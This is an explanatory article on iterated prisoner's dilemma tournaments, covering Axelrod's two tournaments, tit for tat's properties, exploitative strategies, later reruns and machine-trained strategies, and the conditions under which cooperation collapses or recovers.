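# Iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments: tit for tat, exploitative strategies and the collapse of cooperation

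## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what "collapse" means

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for military research, where they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story usually told about it, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying against the other.

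Two countries with tariffs on each other's goods are in much the same position. Both would gain if both dropped their tariffs, but each does better by keeping its own. Rivals like these meet repeatedly, so most research concerns the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and remember the earlier ones. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described two computer tournaments of this game in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both.

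### A single round

Axelrod used the payoffs below, and most later work has kept them.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 for the other |
| Player defects | 5 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore better in both cases (game theorists say it "dominates"). Both players face the same payoffs, so if both reason this way, each earns 1 point instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

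The two players could also take turns exploiting each other. Each would earn 5 in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 per round they would earn from steady cooperation. This result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 7, turn-taking would average 3.5 and beat steady cooperation. The usual definition of the repeated game rules this out by also requiring that twice the reward for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs (here 6 against 5).

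### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

Axelrod's players cannot make binding promises, see the other's move in advance, walk away or alter the payoffs. They can base their choices only on both players' earlier moves, and if one defects now, the other may defect later in response.

How much that threat matters depends on the continuation probability, w, the chance that another round follows the present one. With w = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, because the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + ..., or 1/(1 − w). Axelrod also lets w cover a player's preference for points now over points later, which doesn't change the arithmetic. When w drops, cooperation can break down. Axelrod's example is a manufacturer heading for bankruptcy, whose best customers begin to find fault with the goods and refuse to pay because they no longer expect to need this supplier again.

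Now take a player who faces tit for tat and wonders whether to keep cooperating. Steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). Permanent defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after it, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

A subtler plan is to defect, cooperate while tit for tat retaliates, then defect again. This earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). Cooperation does at least as well when

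3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which simplifies to w ≥ 2/3.

The second plan, turn-taking, sets the stricter test even though it averages only 2.5 a round, because the 5 comes first. If the game is likely to end soon, the player often gets the 5 and never reaches the 0.

| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 | 5.21 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.95 |
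| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 7.81 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 14.00 | 26.32 |

Only these two temptations need checking. Tit for tat's move depends only on what its partner did in the previous round, so the partner is always in one of two situations, with tit for tat about to either cooperate or defect. A move that is best in one of these situations is best every time that situation arises, so the only candidates for the best strategy are steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation. Once w reaches 2/3, therefore, no strategy earns more against tit for tat than steady cooperation.

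All of this assumes that the partner reciprocates. Cooperating with a player who always defects gives points away, however high w is. A player who expects a long game should never defect against someone who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Axelrod concluded that when w is high enough, no single strategy is best against every partner, which is why researchers hold tournaments.

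### The trouble with a known last round

The argument also holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know that the game has exactly 200 rounds, they treat round 200 as a single-round game. No later round remains in which to answer a defection, so both defect. Both can foresee this, and no move in round 199 can change what happens in round 200, so they defect in round 199 too. The same reasoning leads them to defect in round 198 and every round before it.

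An agreed upper limit on the number of rounds undermines cooperation as much as an exact number does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the case of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live a thousand years, so cannot deal with any customer more than a trillion times. If the shopkeeper and a customer reason strictly back from that limit, they never cooperate.

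People mostly don't behave like this. In long games of known length they play much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The backward argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, to be certain that the other is certain too, and to keep believing this after a long run of cooperation that no such player should have offered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that if a rational player thinks there is some chance that the partner is playing tit for tat, there can be an equilibrium in which both cooperate until near the end, though uncooperative equilibria also exist. In his second tournament, Axelrod avoided the problem of a known last round by giving each game a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given round.

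### Strategies as four numbers

A strategy is a rule for choosing a move after any history of play. Many well-known strategies, called memory-one strategies, look only at the previous round. Four probabilities describe each of them: the chance of cooperating after both players cooperated (CC), after the player cooperated and the other defected (CD), after the player defected and the other cooperated (DC), and after both defected (DD).

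| Strategy | Rule | (CC, CD, DC, DD) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate regardless | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | Defect regardless | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit for tat | Copy the other's last move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit for tat | The same, but let a share q of defections pass | (1, q, 1, q) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect forever | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
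| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after a good payoff, change it after a bad one | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. It therefore keeps cooperating after CC, keeps defecting after DC, switches to defection after CD and switches to cooperation after DD. This means it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. For generous tit for tat, a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives q = 1/3 with the payoffs used here.

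The four numbers leave out the opening move, so Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, put a fifth probability for it before the other four. In the table, every strategy except always defect opens with cooperation. The opening can determine the course of the whole game. When a version of tit for tat that starts with a defection meets the ordinary version, the two players take turns exploiting each other endlessly.

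A nice strategy is never the first to defect, a provocable one defects in response to a defection, and a forgiving one goes back to cooperating afterward. Always cooperate is nice but not provocable, while grim trigger is nice and provocable but never forgives. A reciprocator is any strategy whose cooperation depends on the other player's, and an exploiter is built to earn more than its partner by defecting against cooperators.

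### How a tournament works

Axelrod ran his tournaments as round robins. Each entry was a computer program with access to the history of the game so far, and it played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Games in the first tournament lasted 200 rounds, so two steady cooperators earned 600 points each and two steady defectors earned 200 each. Axelrod ranked programs by average score per game, so a program could lose or draw every game and still win the tournament if its average was high enough. Tit for tat can never outscore its partner within a game, because it defects only after the partner has done so.

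A round robin between always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat shows how average scoring works and where it misleads. When each strategy plays 200 rounds against every entry, including a copy of itself, always defect averages 468 points, tit for tat 466 and always cooperate 400. Always defect wins narrowly because of the 1,000 points it takes from always cooperate.

An ecological run continues from there. Each strategy gets copies in proportion to its score, and the new population plays again, generation after generation, with no new strategies entering. In the three-entry example, always defect starts ahead, but the unconditional cooperators it exploits are already declining. By the second generation tit for tat outscores it, 459 to 441. Always defect peaks at about 36 percent of the population one generation later, then declines toward zero, while tit for tat and the surviving unconditional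 cooperators score 600 against each other.

### Three kinds of collapse

That run ends well for cooperation. Others do not, and "collapse" can mean quite different things.

A pair collapse happens when two players who were cooperating fall into lasting mutual defection. Axelrod printed a game between tit for tat and a program called JOSS, which plays tit for tat except that it defects 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperates. The two cooperated for five rounds. JOSS defected in round 6, tit for tat retaliated in round 7, JOSS retaliated in turn, and they alternated until round 25, when another random defection by JOSS led both to defect in the same round. Neither cooperated again. Tit for tat finished with 236 points and JOSS with 241, while cooperating throughout would have given each 600. Tit for tat lost 3 points in round 6 and another 361 in the retaliation that followed.

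Whether a pair can recover depends largely on the last of the four numbers, the probability of cooperating after mutual defection. If it is zero for both players, as in tit for tat and grim trigger, mutual defection is permanent unless there is noise, a small chance that a move goes wrong or that the other player misreads it. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the next round. Strategies with longer memories can also recover. Murase and Baek designed one that recalls three rounds and, unlike grim trigger, can escape mutual defection.

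A population collapse happens when exploiters spread until cooperation has almost vanished. Suppose that 90 percent of a population always cooperates, 10 percent always defects, and w is 0.9. A cooperator earns 30 points from another cooperator and nothing from a defector; a defector earns 50 from a cooperator and 10 from another defector. Defectors do better in any mixture, so if strategies multiply in proportion to their scores, cooperators fall below 1 percent after eight generations and the average score drops from about 29 to about 10. Cooperation does not break down within any pair, since each player always makes the same move, and only the proportions of cooperators and defectors change. If higher-scoring strategies did not spread, one exploited round or one exploited player would make little difference.

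Cooperation can recover, but a lone reciprocator can't restore it. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 9 points a game, while the defectors earn 10 from each other. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each when they meet, and Axelrod calculated that newcomers using the strategy do better than the defectors even if only about 5 percent of their games are with one another. An ecological simulation never revives an extinct strategy, so tit for tat has to be reintroduced by invention or migration. The recovery may not last. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that cooperation in mixed populations of memory-one strategies can keep rising and falling, either in regular cycles or chaotically.

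A resource collapse happens when a group destroys a shared stock, after which the game cannot continue as before. Suppose ten boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each season doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each boat takes 5 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one boat takes 10 tonnes in a single season, the stock recovers to only 90. The boats can restore it to 100 by taking 4 tonnes each the next season. If they each take 5 again instead, the stock falls to 80, then 60, then 20, and they catch the last fish four seasons after the large catch.

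Up to that point restraint still works, as it does for a quarreling pair, but afterward it earns nothing. Defectors who have ruined a partnership or a population can still get 3 points each by cooperating, because the payoffs have not changed. But even if all the boats cooperated perfectly from the sixth season on, there would be no fish left to conserve.

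## Axelrod's tournaments and the case for tit for tat

In 1979 Axelrod asked game theorists to send him computer programs that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. He had found little advice in existing research on how to play well. Psychologists had run hundreds of experiments, but nearly all on people new to the game, and the mathematical work mostly changed the rules in ways that removed the dilemma. A tournament would pit informed players against each other. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists.

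### The first tournament

Each pair played five games. Tit for tat came first with an average of 504 points a game. Two players who always cooperated would have earned 600 each. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had submitted tit for tat, which was the shortest program entered, at four lines. The longest, at 77 lines, beat only the random player. Most entrants had read Axelrod's account of a trial run in which tit for tat came second, and many had tried to improve on the strategy.

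Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect before the last couple of rounds. The eight nice entries took the first eight places. The lowest of them averaged 472 points, and the best of the other entries averaged 401. A nice entry earned about 600 points in each game against another nice entry or its own copy, and these games made up eight of its fifteen pairings.

The order of the nice programs therefore depended on how they scored against the programs that weren't nice, mostly the two by James Graaskamp and Leslie Downing. Axelrod called such programs kingmakers because they did poorly themselves but determined which program won.

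| Nice entry | Average | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat (Anatol Rapoport) | 504 | 597 | 597 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 |
| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 |

Downing's program kept running estimates of how likely its partner was to cooperate after the program cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever they implied would score best in the long run. Both estimates started at one half, which describes an unresponsive partner, so the program always defected in the first two rounds. Most of the nice entries reacted in ways that kept cooperation from recovering. Friedman's entry, grim trigger, never cooperated again after round 1. Only tit for tat and the Tideman and Chieruzzi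 entry responded in ways that shifted the estimates enough to make cooperation the better choice.

Tit for tat was the only entry that did well with both kingmakers, and it would not have won if either had been absent. If Graaskamp's program is left out and the averages are recomputed from the published scores, Tideman and Chieruzzi win with 514 points to tit for tat's 498. If Downing's is left out instead, Nydegger wins with 509.

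### The programs that would have won

Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten tit for tat in the same field. One was tit for two tats, which defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. He had mailed it to the entrants as a sample submission, but nobody entered it. It would have averaged 532 points. Look Ahead, which borrowed its methods from computer chess and had won the trial run, would have averaged 520. The third was Downing's program with different starting estimates. If it had begun by assuming that its partners were responsive, it would have averaged 542 and come first instead of tenth.

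Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive, too unforgiving and too pessimistic about their partners. He thought most of them had stopped their analysis one step short. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately, and the entrants had generally allowed for the chance that the partner might retaliate. But a program that answers the retaliation with another defection starts an exchange that may never end. JOSS, a version of tit for tat that occasionally defects unprovoked, averaged 304 points largely because so many of its partners retaliated and it retaliated back.

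### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second, much larger round. Axelrod sent all the entrants a full analysis of the first round, including the three programs that would have won it, so they also knew that their rivals had read it. The 62 entries came from six countries, many from hobbyists who had seen notices in magazines for users of small computers. The youngest entrant was ten. Axelrod again added a random player.

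Axelrod drew five game lengths at random (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair to keep the last round unpredictable. The games averaged 151 rounds, so two players who always cooperated with each other would each average 453 points a game.

The rules let anyone submit any program, including someone else's, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat. It won again, narrowly, with 434.7 points to the runner-up's 433.9. This time 39 of the 62 entries were nice, including 14 of the top 15 and only one of the bottom 15, though the scores of the nice entries and the rest were no longer clearly separated. The correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58. The field had also become more cooperative, with the average score per round rising from 2.10 to 2.60.

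The programs that would have won the first tournament did much worse in the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit for two tats and came 24th. Downing and another entrant each submitted the improved version of Downing's program, and both finished in the bottom half. Axelrod's explanation was that some entrants had learned from his report to be nice and forgiving, while others had noticed that if the field was going to be nice and forgiving, they might gain by exploiting it.

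### Tester and Tranquilizer

David Gladstein's Tester defects in the first round to test whether its partner retaliates. If the partner ever defects, Tester cooperates once as an apology and then plays tit for tat. If the partner doesn't retaliate, Tester cooperates in rounds 2 and 3 and then defects in every second round. The table shows the first six rounds against three kinds of partner (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the average score over the five game lengths.

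| Partner | Tester's moves | Partner's moves | Tester's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | D C C C C C | C D C C C C | 452 | 452 |
| Tit for two tats | D C C D C D | C C C C C C | 603 | 227 |
| Grim trigger | D C C D D D | C D D D D D | 153 | 158 |

Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates. Tester also exploited the three versions of Downing's program in the field. They calculated that a partner who cooperated a little more than half the time was worth cooperating with, so they kept cooperating and scored 227 points each. Tit for tat defected in round 2, Tester stopped exploiting it, and each lost only one point.

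Five entries let Tester exploit them indefinitely, and it earned about 150 points more from each than it would have by cooperating, a gain of some 750 points. Against eleven others it scored below 200 in games that were almost entirely mutual defection, which lowered its total by more than 2,700 points. It finished 46th.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer was more patient, cooperating for the first dozen or two dozen rounds before trying an unprovoked defection. If the partner doesn't retaliate, it defects more often, but as long as it is averaging at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or in more than a quarter of the rounds. These limits helped it avoid some retaliation but also capped its score at 3.5 points a round against a partner that never retaliated, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Tranquilizer scored over 500 against five entries, including all three Downing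 versions, but under 200 against Friedman's, and finished 27th.

Tester and Tranquilizer did not do well, but they strongly affected which of the nice entries did. Axelrod found that scores with just five of the entries predicted almost all of the variation in the final results. Two of the five were Tester and Tranquilizer. The other three were nice, so every nice entry got the full 453 points from each of them.

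The only exploiter near the top was Paul Harrington's program, in eighth place. It mostly played tit for tat, but it always defected in round 37 and then defected at random more and more often, stopping the random defections if its partner retaliated at once. This went badly against Jonathan Pinkley's program, which kept count of how often its partner cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes. As Harrington's defections piled up, Pinkley's program calculated that cooperating was not worthwhile after being exploited, and soon afterward that it was not worthwhile even after mutual cooperation. Harrington's program scored 37 points less against Pinkley's than tit for tat did.

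### Exploiters without victims

Axelrod then extended the second tournament into an ecological simulation. By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked entries had fallen to half their original numbers. By the fiftieth, the bottom third had nearly disappeared, and most of the middle third had begun to shrink.

For about two hundred generations Harrington's program spread along with the successful nice ones, because it did well against weak programs. As the weak programs disappeared, a growing share of its games were against programs that punished it, so its average score fell. By the thousandth generation it was extinct too. Tit for tat avoided this problem because most of its points came from mutual cooperation with programs that were also spreading. It led from start to finish, and after a thousand generations it was the most common program and still growing faster than any other.

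Nobody could write a new exploiter in response to the population in generation 500, so the run is good evidence about the exploiters of 1980 but weaker evidence about later ones.

Axelrod also recomputed the tournament six times, each time giving one part of the field five times its real weight, and tit for tat won five of the six. Robert Leyland's program, which had come 49th in the real tournament, won the sixth. It began by cooperating and then tested how much it could defect without retaliation. It had scored 90 points more than tit for tat against Pinkley's program, which had five times its real weight in that recomputation.

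### What Axelrod thought tit for tat got right

Axelrod credited tit for tat's two victories to four properties (niceness, provocability, forgiveness and clarity) and also advised players not to be envious. The evidence for these properties varies considerably in strength.

Niceness has the strongest support. In the first tournament, the top eight entries were all nice and the rest were not, and the second tournament produced nearly the same split. Nice players can't start a feud, and they earn the full reward for cooperation from each other, which is the highest average that two players using the same strategy can get. But the advantage depends on meeting enough partners who return the cooperation, and on games long enough for the gains to add up.

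The case for provocability rests on the examples of Tester and Tranquilizer and on a short proof. Suppose a nice strategy never responded to a defection in some particular round, say round 20. A newcomer that defected only in round 20 would then score higher than the players using the nice strategy. So a nice strategy can resist every possible newcomer only if any first defection carries some risk of a response, though the response need not be certain or immediate.

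The two tournaments gave mixed evidence on how forgiving a strategy should be. Tit for two tats, which is more forgiving than tit for tat, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Grim trigger, which never forgives, did poorly for a nice entry in both. (Axelrod calls grim trigger, Friedman's entry, the lowest-scoring nice program of the first tournament, although his own table puts Davis's slightly below it.) Axelrod concluded that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the field. He favored more where the main danger is an endless feud and less where it is exploitation, and he thought answering one defection with one defection was a reasonable middle. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter 1983), an article in *Scientific American*, reports that Anatol Rapoport cautioned against overstating tit for tat's advantages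 and thought it sometimes retaliated too harshly.

The argument for clarity is that a partner who can see that each defection will bring exactly one in return has a good reason to stop defecting. A program too complicated to read looks random, and the best reply to a random player is to defect every time. Hofstadter notes that the program that finished last in the second tournament, below the random player, responded to its partners so inscrutably that it seemed not to respond at all. Still, short programs did no better than long ones on average. Tit for tat was also already famous, and entrants wrote their programs expecting to meet it, so simplicity alone can't explain its success.

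The advice against envy follows from how tit for tat scored its points. It never outscored a partner in the first tournament, losing 225 to 230 to JOSS and 441 to 442 to the random player, and tying both Downing and Graaskamp at 597. Scott Feld's program outscored 12 of its 14 partners but finished eleventh, with 328 points. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-ranked the entries by the number of partners they outscored, and tit for tat dropped from first to last. (This is Amnon Rapoport, who had entered the first tournament with William Stein.) They argue that the ranking depends on the criterion, the tournament's format and the payoffs. Axelrod would answer that outscoring a partner is the wrong goal in a game where both sides can do well. In his classes, he told pairs of students to play as if each point were worth a dollar and to ignore the other's total,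 but they compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one would defect to get ahead, the other would defect to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with less.

### How cooperation gets started among defectors

All of these virtues presuppose that somebody out there will reciprocate. Reciprocators who arrive among defectors in a small cluster have only each other, and Axelrod's figure of about 5 percent for the games they must play together comes from a weighted average. With w at 0.9, a newcomer earns 30 points from another newcomer and 9 from a defector. If p is the share of its games that are with other newcomers, its average score is

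30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p > 1/21.

The newcomers are so rare that the natives hardly ever meet one, so the natives' average stays at 10.

The same calculation works for any w. A game with a defector leaves a newcomer 1 point worse off than a native, and a game with another newcomer leaves it 2/(1 − w) points better off. The longer games are likely to last, the smaller the share of their games newcomers need to play with each other. That share is one in five when w is 0.5 and about one in 579 at the second tournament's w of 0.99654. (Axelrod says one in a thousand is enough, which doesn't quite fit his own formula.) No strategy can succeed with a smaller share than tit for tat, because tit for tat cooperates only once with a defector and always with its own kind. When w is 0.9, newcomers who make up more than 1/17 of the population come out ahead even if everyone meets at random.

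Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players, even in clusters. With w at 0.9, a defector gets 14 points from a tit-for-tat player and 10 from another defector, while tit-for-tat players get 30 from each other. Axelrod compared this to a ratchet, because cooperation can take over a population of defectors and defectors can't then reverse the change.

The weak point in Axelrod's ratchet is his definition of invasion. A newcomer invades only if it scores higher than the existing players, and an unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players scores exactly the same as they do. Selection doesn't remove it, so its numbers can grow by chance. A defector gets 50 points against an unconditional cooperator, and once unconditional cooperators make up more than four-ninths of the population, a lone defector averages more than 30 points and outscores every other player.

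## Robustness: why the winner depends on who else is playing

Axelrod described tit for tat's success as robust, and a strategy can be robust in at least four ways. It can have a high average score in one field of entrants, or rank high in many fields. It can resist invasion, meaning that once a whole population uses it, newcomers with other rules can't spread. And it can sustain cooperation in a population for a long time.

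In a population of players who always defect, a lone newcomer can't outscore the defectors, however long the games last. But always defect scores poorly in most tournaments, and a population that uses it never cooperates. In a population of players who always cooperate, everyone earns 3 points a round until a defector arrives and exploits them. Tit for tat had the highest average score in two tournaments, both with fields that Axelrod had assembled.

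### Rerunning the second tournament

Nobody can rerun Axelrod's first tournament, because the code is lost and only his report survives. The entries to the second, written in Fortran, are still online at the University of Michigan. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got these entries working on modern computers and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, without rewriting their rules. They kept Axelrod's five game lengths but ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some entries make random moves, so a single run depends partly on luck.

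Tit for tat again had the highest average, 2.878 points a round, and won about 63 percent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, labeled k42r in the code, came third in 1980 but won about 31 percent of the reruns. Seven other entries won the rest. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but k42r could easily have won with different random numbers.

Most entries finished within three places of their original rank. Two moved ten places. Tester rose from 46th to 36th, and Danny Champion's program, the runner-up in 1980, fell to 12th. Champion's code never reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one game to the next. Knight and colleagues fixed this bug but could not establish whether it had affected the original result.

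In its normal state k42r plays much like tit for tat, with added routines for escaping mutual defection and endless alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the partner looks random or mostly defects. These routines were of little use in 1980, when the field cooperated on 75 percent of moves and only the bottom 14 percent of entries cooperated less than half the time.

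Adding a few more entries to the 1980 field would usually have left tit for tat the winner. The library held 209 strategies that had not been in that field. Knight and colleagues played these and the original 63 against each other, then used the scores to work out the results of all 78.8 million tournaments that add one, two, three or four of the new strategies to the original field. Tit for tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one new strategy, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. Knight and colleagues do not explain this uneven pattern. Most of the other wins went to k42r. Even when four were added, the new strategies won fewer than 2 percent of the tournaments.

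Although this result seems to favor tit for tat, Knight (2025) argues, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the 1980 field suited the strategy unusually well and that generalizing from it is a mistake. Only four of the 67 entries are new, so the exercise mostly measures how strongly the original entries favor their original winner.

Larger changes to the field did unseat it:

| Field | Winner | Tit for tat | k42r |
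|---|---|---|---|
| The 1980 entries, 25,000 reruns | Tit for tat | 1st | 2nd |
| The 1980 entries plus those of a small 2012 tournament | A generous strategy, ZD-GTFT-2 | 4th | 2nd |
| The 1980 entries with 1 percent noise | Another 1980 entry | Below 10th | 10th |
| All 272 strategies | A trained lookup table | Below 16th | 16th |

In the field of 272, k42r did best of all the 1980 entries. Noise helped some of the others. The best 1980 entry came 5th with 1 percent noise and 3rd with 5 percent. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entrants had written programs too elaborate for the easier conditions of 1980, and that the added complexity helped in harder ones. They also point out that a noisy rerun is unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

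### Changing the format, the scoring and the payoffs

The winner also depends on the format the organizer chooses, not just the field. Rapoport and colleagues used the published scores of the first tournament to work out the results of a two-stage contest. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the three group winners met in a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for tat reached the final most often, in 42 percent of cases, but won only 11 percent of the contests. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent, and the program that Amnon Rapoport himself had entered with Stein won 25 percent.

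The difference came from the last two rounds. Both programs cooperated with tit for tat for 198 rounds, earning 594 points, and then defected twice. The defections earned them 5 points and then 1, for a total of 600, while tit for tat earned 0 and 1 and finished with 595. In the original round robin, this advantage was small compared with the hundreds of points at stake against the two kingmakers. In a final among nice programs, 5 points often decided the winner. Defecting at the end works only if the players know when the game will end, so this result weakens the case for tit for tat in the first tournament more than in the second.

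The scoring rule matters even more. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between a program's points and the number of partners it outscored.

They also questioned the payoffs. Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah had tested people on seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 percent. The least cooperative version paid 50 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 each for mutual cooperation, −1 each for mutual defection and −50 for being exploited. With those payoffs, cooperating with tit for tat beats permanent defection only when

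1/(1 − w) ≥ 50 − w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 49/51, or about 0.96.

Alternating between defection and cooperation gives the same threshold. For reciprocity to deter exploitation, players would have to expect games of about 25 rounds, compared with three under Axelrod's payoffs.

### Strategies trained to win

Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs by hand and had to guess which opponents they would face. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a computer to search for strategies that scored well against the library. For most of these strategies, the computer started with 40 candidates, scored each one, kept the best ten, refilled the group with altered copies and repeated this for 500 generations.

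They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with games of 200 rounds. The top eleven strategies by median score were all trained. Tit for tat never won. The winner was a 64-entry lookup table that sets its next move based on its partner's first two and last two moves and its own last two moves.

A simpler trained strategy shows how such strategies beat tit for tat. It looks only at the previous round, and its four probabilities of cooperating are (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), against (1, 0, 1, 0) for tit for tat. It forgives an unprovoked defection about half the time. The main difference is the third number. If the partner cooperates while the strategy is retaliating, tit for tat goes back to cooperating, but the trained strategy keeps defecting, earning 5 points a round, until the partner defects too. Because it never defects first, it still earns 3 points a round with other nice strategies.

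The trained strategies exploit others more carefully than Tester and Tranquilizer did in 1980. They wait for weaker programs to defect and then take advantage of those that fail to defend themselves, rather than provoking a partner to find out whether it retaliates. In the same tournament, always defect typically outscored its partner in 162 of its 175 matches, while the winning lookup table did so in about 48. None of the 15 highest-scoring strategies was among the 15 that won the most matches.

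The trained strategies had an advantage because their training had included many of the programs they later played. Their success shows that a designer who knows the opponents can beat tit for tat, but it is weaker evidence of how the same strategies would do against unfamiliar ones.

### Thousands of random fields

In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew about 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies from the library and picked a game length of up to 200 rounds for each. They ran each field in four formats, for some 45,600 tournaments in total: fixed length, noise, a chance of ending after every round, and noise combined with a chance of ending. For the main analysis, they excluded tournaments in which the chance of noise or of ending was above 0.1. They scored each strategy by its rank, from 0 for first place to 1 for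 last, and compared the strategies' median ranks.

Trained strategies took ten of the top 15 places in the fixed-length format. DBS, a program built to tell mistakes from deliberate defections, had a median rank of 0 in the noisy format, so it won at least half of its tournaments there. It came 13th in the fixed-length format and missed the top 15 in both formats with an uncertain ending. Tit for tat ranked lower. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis of these simulations, reports its median rank in fixed-length games as 0.34, about a third of the way down the table.

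Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well everywhere, with a few exceptions. One is a program that Harper and colleagues trained under 5 percent noise, which finished in the top four in all four formats. Training in varied conditions seems to have made it a good generalist. However, all the random fields came from the same library, which contains only strategies that people have thought to write or train.

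### Why defectors win short games

When Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a game ending after each round take any value up to 1, defecting strategies ranked highest. Always defect had a median rank of 0.014, where 0 is best. It and similar strategies became dominant once that chance reached about 0.1, when games last ten rounds on average.

A tournament entry needs the highest average score over the whole field, and some of the field can be exploited. An entry can therefore win without being the best reply to tit for tat, which is already steady cooperation in games that average three rounds. The table compares always defect with tit for tat when each meets one of two partners.

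| Average number of rounds | Always defect's gain against always cooperate | Always defect's loss against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 196 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

In long games, always defect's loss against one tit-for-tat player roughly cancels its gain from one unconditional cooperator. In four-round games it takes two tit-for-tat players to cancel that gain, and in two-round games no number is enough, because the game ends before retaliation can leave the defector worse off. Both the gain and the loss shrink as games get shorter, but the loss shrinks proportionally faster. Always defect also scores one point more against another defector than tit for tat would.

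When Glynatsi and Knight counted only tournaments in which a match had less than a 0.1 chance of ending after each turn, the top places went to trained strategies, teams of strategies that pool their choices, and harsh retaliators such as grim trigger.

### Why no strategy is safe from every combination of invaders

In all of these tournaments, the set of competing programs stays fixed. If successful strategies multiply and new ones keep appearing, the competition changes, and a strategy that does well at first may later die out.

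In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) took every pair among 164 strategies and calculated how likely one was to take over a population of the other. Strategies with long memories and elaborate rules did better than many others. But a strategy can be good at takeovers without scoring well. Harper and colleagues had trained some strategies for takeovers, and two of these developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets copies recognize each other. Neither made the top 15 by score in their tournament.

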